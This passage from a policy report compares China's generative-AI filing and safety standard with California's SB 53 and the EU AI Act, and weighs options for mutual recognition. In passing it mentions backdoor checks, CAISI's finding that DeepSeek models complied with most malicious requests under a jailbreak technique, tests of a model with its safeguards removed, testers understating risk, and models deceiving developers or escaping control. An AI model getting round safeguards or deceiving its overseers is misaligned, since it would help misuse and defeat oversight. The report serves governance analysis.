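| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
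| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, breach of privacy | 20 |
| Failure in sensitive services | 2 | Seriously wrong or unhelpful answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

The provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers every language the service supports, and must update it every month. The minimums in the table add up to 1,130, so the provider chooses how to spread the remaining 870. At least 850 of the required questions concern the first two groups.

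To pass, a model must avoid all 31 risks in at least 90% of its sampled answers. The standard tests the model's original output, before any filtering, so a provider can't pass just by blocking risky answers afterwards. The provider also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords to help catch prohibited content.

Two more banks, each with at least 500 questions, test refusals. One contains questions the model must refuse, covering the first two groups. The other contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes. This second bank stops a provider from passing by making its model refuse anything about politics.

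The standard requires the model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce illegal content and to answer the rest, but it sets no percentages. Its predecessor, TC260-003, archived in AGORA as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), required a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first bank and no more than 5% of a sample from the second. A cautious provider would still aim for those figures.

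The standard also restricts training data. A provider may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or unhealthy, a category that covers 29 of the 31 risks. A provider that uses foreign data must combine it with Chinese data in a reasonable proportion. CSET doubts how far regulators can enforce the stricter measures, given how fast Chinese companies release new models.

### A Chinese file compared with a California or EU one

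The next table compares the documents a developer has already prepared for a chatbot's Chinese filing with those it would need for California and the EU's AI Office. It assumes that the underlying model is large enough to fall under the strictest duties in both California and the EU.

| Item | Chinese file | California, SB 53 | EU, AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the duty attaches to | A service offered to the public | The developer and its frontier models, including internal use | The provider and its model |
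| Training data | Sources, filtering, copyright and consent | Nothing | Technical documentation, public summary and copyright policy |
| Tests | Sampled answers across 31 content risks | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Evaluations and adversarial testing, with detailed results |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | No separate category | Required | Required |
| Loss of control | Nothing | Required | Required |
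| Political content | A main subject of the tests | Nothing | No comparable test |
| Security | Backdoor checks; separation of training from public use | Protection of unreleased model weights | Protection of the model and its infrastructure |
| Incidents | Reports of illegal content, under a separate duty | 15 days for most critical safety incidents | 2 to 15 days by type of harm |
| Official review before launch | Yes | No | No |
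| What the public can read | A list entry and filing number | The framework and transparency reports | A training-data summary, and a safety summary where needed |

Some of the Chinese tests come close to covering catastrophic risk. A model that gave instructions for making a nerve agent could lose marks for promoting terrorism or endangering someone's health. The standard also requires checks for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and monitoring for attempts to manipulate the model through its inputs.

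But these tests measure how often a model gives a bad answer, not how much harm its worst answer could do. If testers sampled 1,000 answers, the model could fail on 100 and still pass. An insulting remark about a region and a working recipe for a nerve agent would each count as one failure. A California or EU assessment should instead examine whether the model could give expert help with such a weapon at all, and what would happen if someone bypassed the safeguards.

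The standard has no test for whether a model deceives its developers or escapes their control. Chinese bodies have written voluntary frameworks on such risks, but a provider can file without following one. The provider could therefore reuse little of its Chinese safety assessment in the most important parts of a California framework.

The training-data records would be easier to reuse, at least in Europe. The Chinese standard forbids providers to collect web pages whose owners have refused collection through robots.txt, a file that specifies what automated crawlers may copy. Assessors check this by sampling the data. The EU requires a copyright policy that respects similar refusals. A provider with good records for its Chinese filing could use them to write that policy and the public summary of its training data, though the AI Office would still judge both under EU law.

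Work done in the West likewise helps with only some of China's requirements. An American developer could reuse its tests for discrimination, privacy breaches and backdoors. Its bioweapons evaluations would cover almost none of the required questions, and it would probably have to build the political tests from scratch.

### Foreign companies in China

The Interim Measures do not limit filing to Chinese-owned companies. Article 23 requires foreign investment in generative AI services to follow the laws on foreign investment, which implies that such investment is possible. The provider may also need a telecommunications licence, and China restricts foreign ownership in some licence categories.

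Under Article 20, if a service run from abroad doesn't meet Chinese requirements, the CAC can have other authorities take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it. The article makes no exception for services that comply with their home country's rules. Most foreign models, including those of OpenAI and Google, are officially unavailable in China, according to Sostav's *Apple получила разрешение на запуск Apple Intelligence на iPhone в Китае*, which draws on Reuters. Chinese law is only part of the reason, because OpenAI also refuses to serve users in mainland China.

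Apple's experience shows what a foreign company has to do in China. It filed Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, through a Shanghai subsidiary and completed the filing on 8 July 2026, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號，包括Apple智能、通義萬相、通義千問* (2026). The filing number appears to include the date 16 June 2025. If that is when the application entered the system, the review took almost 13 months, compared with an average of two months in Beijing. Sostav reports that Apple began submitting parts of the service in early 2025 and that China paused the review that June.

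Apple also trained a language model specifically for China with Alibaba's support, and Alibaba's Qwen will provide some features to Chinese users, according to *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator for use on tablets* (2026). Official records for several iPhone models list two filed Alibaba services next to Apple's own. The case is evidence that a foreign company can file, but not that Apple's American model could pass or that its American safety work counted.

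MLex's *China clears Apple, Samsung on-device AI services for smartphone rollout* (2026) reports that Samsung's phone service was on the same July list, alongside services from Chinese manufacturers. Apple and Samsung both sell hardware in China, so they had a strong commercial reason to adapt. A company that offers only a chatbot would have less to gain, and might not want to train its model to meet Chinese political requirements.

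China has loosened its written requirements on using foreign models. The 2024 technical document required providers that built on another company's base model to use one already filed with the authorities. The model-safety chapter of the 2025 standard does not repeat this rule, so a provider could now argue that it may file a service built on a foreign open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). The provider would still have to prove that the model passed all the tests, and the regulator could still refuse.

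None of this amounts to recognition. The Interim Measures encourage international cooperation and Chinese participation in writing international rules, but they give no legal effect to compliance with foreign law. The standard invites outside evaluators to use its methods, and its main text doesn't mention their nationality. Even if the CAC accepted a foreign laboratory's report, the laboratory would have tested the service against Chinese requirements, not American or European ones.

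### The weight of a Chinese filing in the United States and Europe

A Chinese filing cannot qualify a developer for deemed compliance in California, New York or Illinois, because those states' recognition clauses accept only federal documents. A Chinese developer could describe its use of GB/T 45654 in the section of its SB 53 framework on national and international standards, but that would not replace an assessment of catastrophic risk.

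In the EU, a provider that hasn't signed the Code can include a Chinese file in its proof of compliance. The AI Office could give some weight to the file's records on data sources and backdoors. It would have little reason to rely on the filing number, which shows only that the Chinese government found the service acceptable under different rules.

There is also some evidence that success in the Chinese system is a poor indicator of resistance to misuse. In September 2025 CAISI published tests of several DeepSeek models. The most secure of them complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI is a US government agency, and the US treats China as a rival. It also ran downloaded copies of the models, without the filters of DeepSeek's Chinese service. But anyone can download the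 same models and run them without those filters, so their absence is part of the misuse risk.

In October 2026 DeepSeek and MiniMax, another large Chinese developer, completed government registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. The Ministry of Commerce handles this export formality, which is separate from filing with the CAC. Registration allows the technology to leave China but has no bearing on whether a model complies with the law at its destination.

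Chinese export rules could make it harder for Chinese providers to comply with Western laws. A week earlier, the ministry had proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, though it said most AI technology could still be exported. If the AI Office asked a Chinese provider for technical documents describing a controlled technology, the provider might need Beijing's permission to hand them over.

### How Chinese developers meet Western duties

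No large Chinese developer appears to have signed the EU Code or published a framework under SB 53. Many Chinese models may fall below the thresholds, so this is not strong evidence that their developers are defying the rules.

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, is one for which the company published the necessary figures. A standard estimate of training compute multiplies six by the number of parameters active for each piece of text and by the number of pieces, or tokens. V3 used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

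6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

This is about a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a thirtieth of the American one. On that figure, V3 did not make DeepSeek a frontier developer in California. Newer Chinese models are larger, and some may have passed the EU threshold, but developers don't always publish enough information to confirm this.

SB 53 has no exemption for foreign developers. If Alibaba trained a model above the American threshold and offered it in California, its revenue would immediately make it a large frontier developer. California could struggle to collect a penalty from a company with few assets in the state. Until a Chinese company clearly falls under the state laws, nobody can test Chris Lehane's prediction that such companies would ignore them.

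The EU's duties apply from a lower threshold, though they are lighter for open models. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights and basic technical information, does not have to prepare the technical documentation or appoint an EU representative unless the model poses systemic risk. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. The relevant duties for a model like V3 are therefore mostly about data, the area where a Chinese file is most useful.

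Some developers try to avoid the EU. Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models exclude the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the European market but another company builds the model into a product sold there, that company counts as the model's provider. A European start-up that breached Tencent's licence in this way could therefore take on the duties Tencent had avoided.

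European regulators have so far questioned Chinese developers mainly about personal data and consumer protection. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, where it got the data, on what legal basis it used them and whether it stored them in China. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Two days after sending its questions, the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data.

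That June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content because the company had not shown that European users' data had adequate protection in China. The same month, Italy's competition authority opened a case over whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough about false answers. The authority later accepted the company's commitments to improve those warnings.

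A Chinese filing would have been little help in these cases. The standard requires consent before a provider trains on personal information, so DeepSeek may have had records it could use to answer part of the Italian request. But the filing could not establish whether European law allowed the company to send users' data to China.

The AI Office's enforcement powers are still new, and it does not appear to have published any request to a Chinese developer about catastrophic risk, though it may have asked privately. If it opens a case, an existing Chinese filing would at least give it a list of documents to ask for, including the safety assessment and the test questions.

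## Could a bridge between Chinese filing and Western regimes be built?

Regulators in California or Brussels are unlikely to accept a Chinese filing as meeting their own requirements, because the filing mainly shows that a service avoids prohibited content. Governments could more plausibly agree to use particular pieces of each other's evidence, such as a laboratory's test for biological risk or a report of a serious incident. China already accepts foreign evidence in some other industries, though mostly for products with little political content.

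### What recognition has needed in other fields

Drug manufacturing offers the most detailed precedent. In 1998 the EU and the United States agreed to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, but they never fully implemented the agreement, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). They replaced the agreement's rules on drugs with the EU-US Joint Committee's *Decision No 1/2017* (2017) and began relying on each other's inspections in November 2017.

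Under the 2017 rules, each side had to assess the other's inspectorates before relying on them. The two systems had to be similar enough that each side could tell from the other's inspections whether a factory had met its legal requirements, but their procedures did not have to be identical. The seven criteria included legal powers, trained inspectors, sufficient resources and proper handling of conflicts of interest.

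An inspectorate in an EU country had to give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) quite a lot of material:

- the report of an audit, including a factory inspection that the FDA had the chance to observe
- four inspection reports
- training records for the inspectors who had carried out those inspections
- a signed questionnaire on conflicts of interest
- a list of the factories it oversaw

The FDA approved the inspectorates in batches over almost two years. It approved Slovakia's last, on 11 July 2019, four days before unfinished assessments could have ended the whole arrangement.

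Even now, each side accepts only part of the other's work. The EU-US Joint Committee defines accepting an inspection report as relying on its factual findings, so the importing authority still decides what those facts mean under its own law. It can refuse a report if it has specific evidence of a serious problem. It can also inspect the factory itself or suspend its recognition of the other inspectorate. Human vaccines were still outside the arrangement in June 2026.

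FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* lists similar agreements with Switzerland and the United Kingdom, but none with China. Since October 2025, however, EU authorities have been able to rely, case by case, on FDA inspections outside the United States. An FDA inspection of a factory in China could therefore spare EU inspectors the trip, without either side relying on a Chinese inspector.

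A second precedent is the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, under which about 30 governments accept each other's security evaluations of products such as firewalls and smart cards. The evaluations have seven levels of assurance. Members must generally accept certificates only up to level 2, but they accept some up to level 4 if they have agreed on detailed requirements for that type of product. Before 2014 the general limit was level 4. The higher levels depend more on the evaluator's own judgement, so a government that accepts them has to trust the evaluator more.

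China uses the Common Criteria as a national standard but is not a member of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. Sharing a method has therefore not been enough to get Chinese certificates recognized abroad.

### What China has agreed to recognise

China's 2008 agreement with New Zealand lets approved bodies in each country test and certify certain electrical goods for the other's market. A New Zealand manufacturer can have a product certified for China without sending it there. But the New Zealand body tests the product against Chinese requirements, so China did not have to change its own rules.

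China also belongs to the IECEE, an international scheme for testing and certifying electrical products. A laboratory in one member country tests a product against a common international standard, and certification bodies in other member countries use the results, though they can ask for extra tests where national rules differ. Experts from other members check the laboratories, so a German certification body has outside evidence that a Chinese laboratory is competent.

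China goes further in aviation, where its law treats foreign flight-crew licences as valid if the requirements behind them meet the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) (Trager, Harack and colleagues, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, 2023). This recognition clause is much like California's, except that the foreign rule must meet an international minimum instead of a Chinese one.

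The most relevant agreement for AI may be the standard contract for personal data between Hong Kong and nine mainland cities, because the CAC, which runs the filing system, helped to create it. Since December 2023, companies on either side have been able to use it to send personal data across the boundary. Each party files the contract with its own authority and still has to obey its own law. The recipient may not pass the data outside the region.

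That contract shows that the CAC can share a procedure with an authority that applies different data protection law. It is weak evidence that the CAC could do the same with a foreign government, because Hong Kong is part of China and Beijing has final authority there.

Electrical safety and crew licences are also easier subjects than AI content. A New Zealand laboratory can test a kettle for electric shock risk without taking a position on Chinese politics. To approve a chatbot under the Chinese standard, it would have to decide whether answers about separatism or national heroes were acceptable. The CAC would probably be very reluctant to leave that decision to a foreign laboratory, and many such laboratories would refuse the work. Any bridge would therefore have to exclude the political tests.

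### China's own work on frontier risk

Two Chinese documents deal with the risks that California and the EU care about most. One is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which China's national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2025 with the CAC's backing. The framework's list of risks includes loss of human control and help with nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It also suggests grading risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread.

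The framework is guidance, however, and sets no capability level at which a developer must stop or add safeguards. The AI Office could learn from it which risks Chinese officials take seriously, but not whether a particular developer had tested for them.

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is closer to a Western safety framework. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published it in July 2025. Crossing one of its "yellow lines" is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards, while its "red lines" mark risks that the developer should not accept. To judge how close a model is to a line, an assessor considers where the model is deployed, who might cause the harm and which of the model's capabilities would make it possible.

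The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. This list is close to the four risks that every signatory of the EU Code of Practice must assess, although the Code also includes nuclear and radiological weapons.

The laboratory has also tried the method on Chinese and American models. In a technical report that accompanied the framework, it found that none had crossed a red line. For biological and chemical risks, it could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line, and it said more detailed work was needed. Those models are now old, but the report shows that a Chinese institute can produce the kind of evidence the AI Office would want and will publish a result that isn't wholly reassuring.

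Neither document binds DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other developer. The CAC could change that by adding a frontier-risk assessment to the file for the largest models. A Western regulator could then use that assessment, even if no government signed an agreement.

### The possible bridges

The table compares five possible bridges.

| Bridge | Legal instrument | Who would adopt it | What others must be able to check | Main obstacle |
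|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of test results | An EU–China agreement with an annex on model tests | The EU and the Chinese government | The model tested, the method, the full results and the tester's independence | Secrecy, and no shared way of assessing testers |
| A shared ISO/IEC standard | A European harmonised standard and a matching Chinese one | Standards bodies, the European Commission and the CAC | Whether the developer followed the standard | Little agreement on how to test for the worst risks |
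| A common incident format | A memorandum between governments | The US and Chinese governments, perhaps with the EU | That an incident happened, and whether it is still under way | No agreed definition of an incident |
| A neutral evaluator | Contracts with developers, and memoranda with regulators | A third country's testing institute | The evaluator's competence and its handling of secrets | Access to the models |
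| Jurisdictional certification | An international organisation, backed by national import laws | Participating governments | Whether each country enforces the minimum rules | Rivalry between the leading AI powers |

US states could join very few of these arrangements, because they cannot sign treaties and their recognition clauses cover only federal documents. Any bridge between Chinese filing and California's law would therefore have to go through the federal government.

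### A biological-risk test at the AI Office

Accepting test results requires the least new law in the EU. A provider that hasn't signed the Code can already submit any evidence it has, and the AI Office can decide how much weight to give it. An agreement with China could add a duty to consider certain results, as the drug agreement does for inspection reports.

Suppose a Chinese developer releases an open-weight model in Europe in 2027. The model is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai has tested whether it could help someone make a dangerous virus, using 200 unpublished questions about fixing failed virology experiments. The results are as follows:

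| Who answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Practising virologists, on average | 40% |
| The model with its safeguards, which made it refuse most questions | 12% |
| The model with its safeguards removed | 55% |

The laboratory relies on the 12% figure and concludes that the risk is acceptable. The AI Office would probably care more about the 55%, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. It would first want to know whether 110 correct answers out of 200 could be luck. The usual margin of error is:

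1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.07

The model's true score on questions of this kind is therefore probably between 48% and 62%, which is above the virologists' average. This is a reason to treat the risk as serious, though it doesn't prove that the model could guide a beginner through real laboratory work, which also takes practical skill. The AI Office could accept every fact in the Chinese report and still reject its conclusion, which is how the EU and the United States treat each other's drug inspections.

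Before relying on the facts, the AI Office would have to check several things.

The laboratory could give the AI Office a digital fingerprint of the weights it tested, so the office could check that they match the released model. For an open-weight model, this check takes minutes. If the developer kept the weights on its own servers, the office would have to trust the developer or get access to the weights.

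A tester can make a model look safe by using poor prompts. To judge how hard the tester tried, the AI Office would want the prompts, the tools the model could use and a record of how the laboratory removed the safeguards.

The AI Office could check the laboratory's reported score by asking the model 50 secret questions of its own. If the model answered 28 correctly, or 56%, this would support the laboratory's figure. If it answered 45 correctly, either the laboratory had understated the model's ability or the office's questions were easier. The office could find out which by giving both sets of questions to a second model. With 50 questions, the margin of error is about 14 points, so this check would reveal only a large discrepancy.

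One possible tester, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, develops its own models and depends on government support. Neither fact proves bias, but the AI Office would need to know who paid for the test and who could have changed the report.

The laboratory might not be free to answer all these questions. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Chinese officials could well decide that the AI Office is such a body when it enforces the AI Act. The export controls that China proposed in October might also cover some of the technical records. If officials refused permission, the AI Office would have only a summary, which would be weak evidence.

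The AI Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For an open-weight model, it could download the weights and test the model. The Chinese results would help mainly by saving the Commission time and helping it decide what to test. They would be more useful for a closed model, but also harder to check.

Even a perfect test would satisfy only part of one duty. The developer would still have to assess the other risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control, secure the model and report serious incidents. The test would also not help with the developer's Chinese filing, because the national standard has no separate category for biological weapons.

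### A shared standard

A common technical standard could help bridge the Chinese and EU regimes, as it could the EU and US ones, without an agreement between governments. China and the EU countries all take part in the ISO/IEC committee on AI. If that committee agreed on a method for testing frontier models, and the Commission and the CAC each accepted a version of it, a developer could run one set of tests for both regimes.

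ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, and China has adopted it as a national standard. A company can therefore earn a certificate that people in both China and Europe understand. But the certificate only shows that the company has procedures for managing risk, not whether a particular model can help someone make a virus.

A standard for frontier testing would have to be much more specific about method. It could require a minimum number of questions, a comparison with human experts and a test with safeguards removed. But the questions themselves would have to stay secret, because developers could train their models on them and some would be dangerous to publish.

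The IECEE scheme could be a model for handling the remaining differences. Its members use a common standard and add national tests where they need them. China could keep its political tests as a national addition, and the EU could do the same for risks to fundamental rights. This would be a fairly modest bridge, but neither side would have to approve of the other's law.

### A neutral evaluator

A third country could test models for both sides. For example, an institute in Singapore could test a Chinese model and send the results to both the AI Office and the CAC. The AI Office might trust these results more than those from a Chinese laboratory, and the CAC might trust them more than those from an American one. Singapore already takes part in joint testing with the EU, the United States and others through an international network of AI safety institutes, which does not include China.

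A country with both suitable law and the trust of both sides may be hard to find. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares twenty AI "middle powers", counting the EU as one. It finds that almost all of them address the same four functions in similar terms but differ on nearly everything else. Only the EU and South Korea define the models they cover by a property of the model itself and add a numerical threshold. Singapore defines them only by the kind of output they produce.

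South Korea would therefore understand the EU's requirements best. But it is an American military ally, so Beijing might hesitate to let a Korean institute examine an unreleased Chinese model. Singapore has better relations with both sides but no frontier AI law of its own. An evaluator could work without one by testing against a method the two regulators had chosen, but it would still need people with rare skills, very secure computers and a good reason for developers to give it access to their models.

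The main difficulty is giving evaluators access to the model. A developer could let them query it remotely, which would protect the weights but might not be enough for a thorough test. Sending the weights abroad would create a new target for thieves. Evaluators could instead travel to the developer, as FDA inspectors travel to foreign factories, and work on its machines. That seems the most realistic option, although the host government would control who could enter the country.

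### Certifying countries instead of companies

The most ambitious bridge, proposed by Trager and colleagues, is an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions rather than individual companies or models.

It would work roughly like this:

1. Governments, companies and independent experts agree on minimum standards for civilian AI.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and has its own regulator enforce them.
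3. The organisation checks whether the country has adopted the rules and is able to enforce them.
4. Countries that take part ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They can also refuse to export AI chips to those jurisdictions.

Under this plan, the EU would accept a Chinese regulator's supervision of DeepSeek without having to examine DeepSeek's file, because the organisation had certified China. This goes much further than accepting a single test, since one certificate would cover every developer in the country.

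The paper suggests two ways to address common weaknesses in international agreements. National regulators would inspect their own companies and act as a "firewall" for trade secrets, so foreign inspectors would not need to see how a leading model works. The organisation could also require countries to adopt the import ban before it certified them. Punishment for breaking the rules would then be automatic unless other countries acted to stop it. The paper presents this requirement only as an option and predicts that the stricter agreement would need more political will at the start.

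Trager and colleagues model this on existing bodies, including ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The share of countries complying with the task force's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but Trager and colleagues concede that it is much harder to tell whether money laundering has fallen. Compliance with AI standards could likewise rise without clear evidence that models were safer if the organisation counted laws instead of checking the models' safety.

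No major AI power would clearly qualify under the plan today. In one version, a developer would need a licence for any model trained with more than 10^24 operations, including DeepSeek's V3, which is below the EU and American thresholds. Chinese filing works like a licence but doesn't cover internal use, and the three US states and the EU don't license frontier models at all. China, the EU and the United States would all have to rewrite their laws. The paper allows other ways of meeting the standards, so licensing is not essential to the plan.

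Rivalry between countries is a bigger obstacle than drafting an agreement. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that powerful countries share an interest in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons but have different interests in AI. Some might use the monitoring to learn about a rival's best models. China also has little incentive to accept foreign checks. It would presumably want American chips in return, but Trager and colleagues expect certification to be only one condition for receiving them. The United States restricts chip sales to China for strategic reasons that would remain even if China had a good safety record.

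A group of friendly countries could start without China and admit it later. That would be easier to negotiate, but to join, China would have to accept rules it had no part in writing. It has done so in other fields, as when it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, though only after about 15 years of talks.

### The US–China incident channel

The only official US–China arrangement so far covers incidents. Chinese officials led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng and American officials led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the talks as candid and constructive.

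On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements. They are almost identical, but the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.

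In November, Bessent said the channel should let either side warn the other promptly about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This exchange is the part of the dialogue most relevant to recognition, because regulators can't accept each other's tests until they understand how the other side tests. But it doesn't commit either government to accept the other's results.

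The public statements omit most of the details the channel would need to work. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, asking whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that nobody has said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

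Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country.

Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, generally within four hours. The rules would probably cover an AI agent that broke into a hospital's computers, but might not cover a model that deceived its developer without causing a cyber incident.

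The United States has a gap at the federal level. Suppose an American developer's agent accidentally shuts down a hospital in Shenzhen and injures a patient. California could receive a report up to 15 days later and may pass it to the federal government, which could then warn Beijing. Chinese officials would have decided whether it was an attack long before then. New York requires a report within 72 hours, which is still slow for a crisis. If people were still in danger, the developer might have to give notice within 24 hours, but it could notify a local police force that has no link to the channel.

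A short common format for the first alert would help. It could contain the time, the kind of system affected, whether the incident was continuing and whom to call. It wouldn't need the developer's name or model details. California's form already includes the date and a plain description, so a federal official could prepare much of the alert from a state report.

The channel would connect governments, so it would not reduce any company's paperwork. A Chinese developer that reported an incident to the CAC would still have to report it to the AI Office if the AI Act applied. But the channel could indirectly affect the American recognition clauses. If Congress or a federal agency required developers to report incidents so that the US government had reports to share with China, Cal OES could consider designating that rule under SB 53.

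Progress since September has been slow. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had again tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips.

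The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither government appears to have published an outcome. A few days earlier, Gilad Abiri (2026) had argued in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, which would bring the talks much closer to filing and safety frameworks. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, was less hopeful, telling a panel that the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

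### Secrecy, national security and trust

People all over the world use Chinese open-weight models, so Western governments have a direct interest in knowing what those models can do. They now learn this mostly from their own tests after release. If European regulators gave some credit for a Chinese laboratory's test results, developers would have a commercial reason to run tests that Chinese filing does not require. China and Western governments also both want to keep biological weapons from terrorists.

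National security officials would object that detailed results are dangerous in themselves. A full report on biological risk would show which questions a model answers best and how to get past its safeguards. A rival's military could learn from a report on cyberattacks which model to steal. Trager and colleagues argue that some public-safety tests need little secret knowledge about how a model works. That may well be true of biological tests, but keeping that knowledge secret protects only the developer's trade secrets, and the model's answers could still help someone build a weapon.

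Regulators could reduce this danger by sharing scores and methods first, and letting foreign experts read the answers only in a secure room, though this would make the work harder to check. The International Atomic Energy Agency faces a similar problem when governments share intelligence about suspected nuclear sites, and restricts such material to a few staff who have signed confidentiality agreements.

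Each side has reasons to distrust the other's testers. A Western regulator might fear that Beijing had pressed a laboratory for a reassuring result. Beijing could see a bad result from CAISI as trade policy, because Bessent has called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that US laboratories must keep their lead over them. The drug agreement dealt with doubts about competence by letting each side watch the other's inspectors at work. If the worry is instead that a government will change the report afterwards, repeating part of the test is a better safeguard than watching it, because a false score is hard to defend once someone else has run the same model.

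Some critics would oppose recognition even if the tests were sound. In its 2025 letter, OpenAI asked California to align with leading democracies, which would rule out China. A developer might also advertise that Europe had accepted its "Chinese safety file", and customers could take this as approval of the file's political tests. The AI Office could avoid that by stating exactly which test it had used and not mentioning the filing number.
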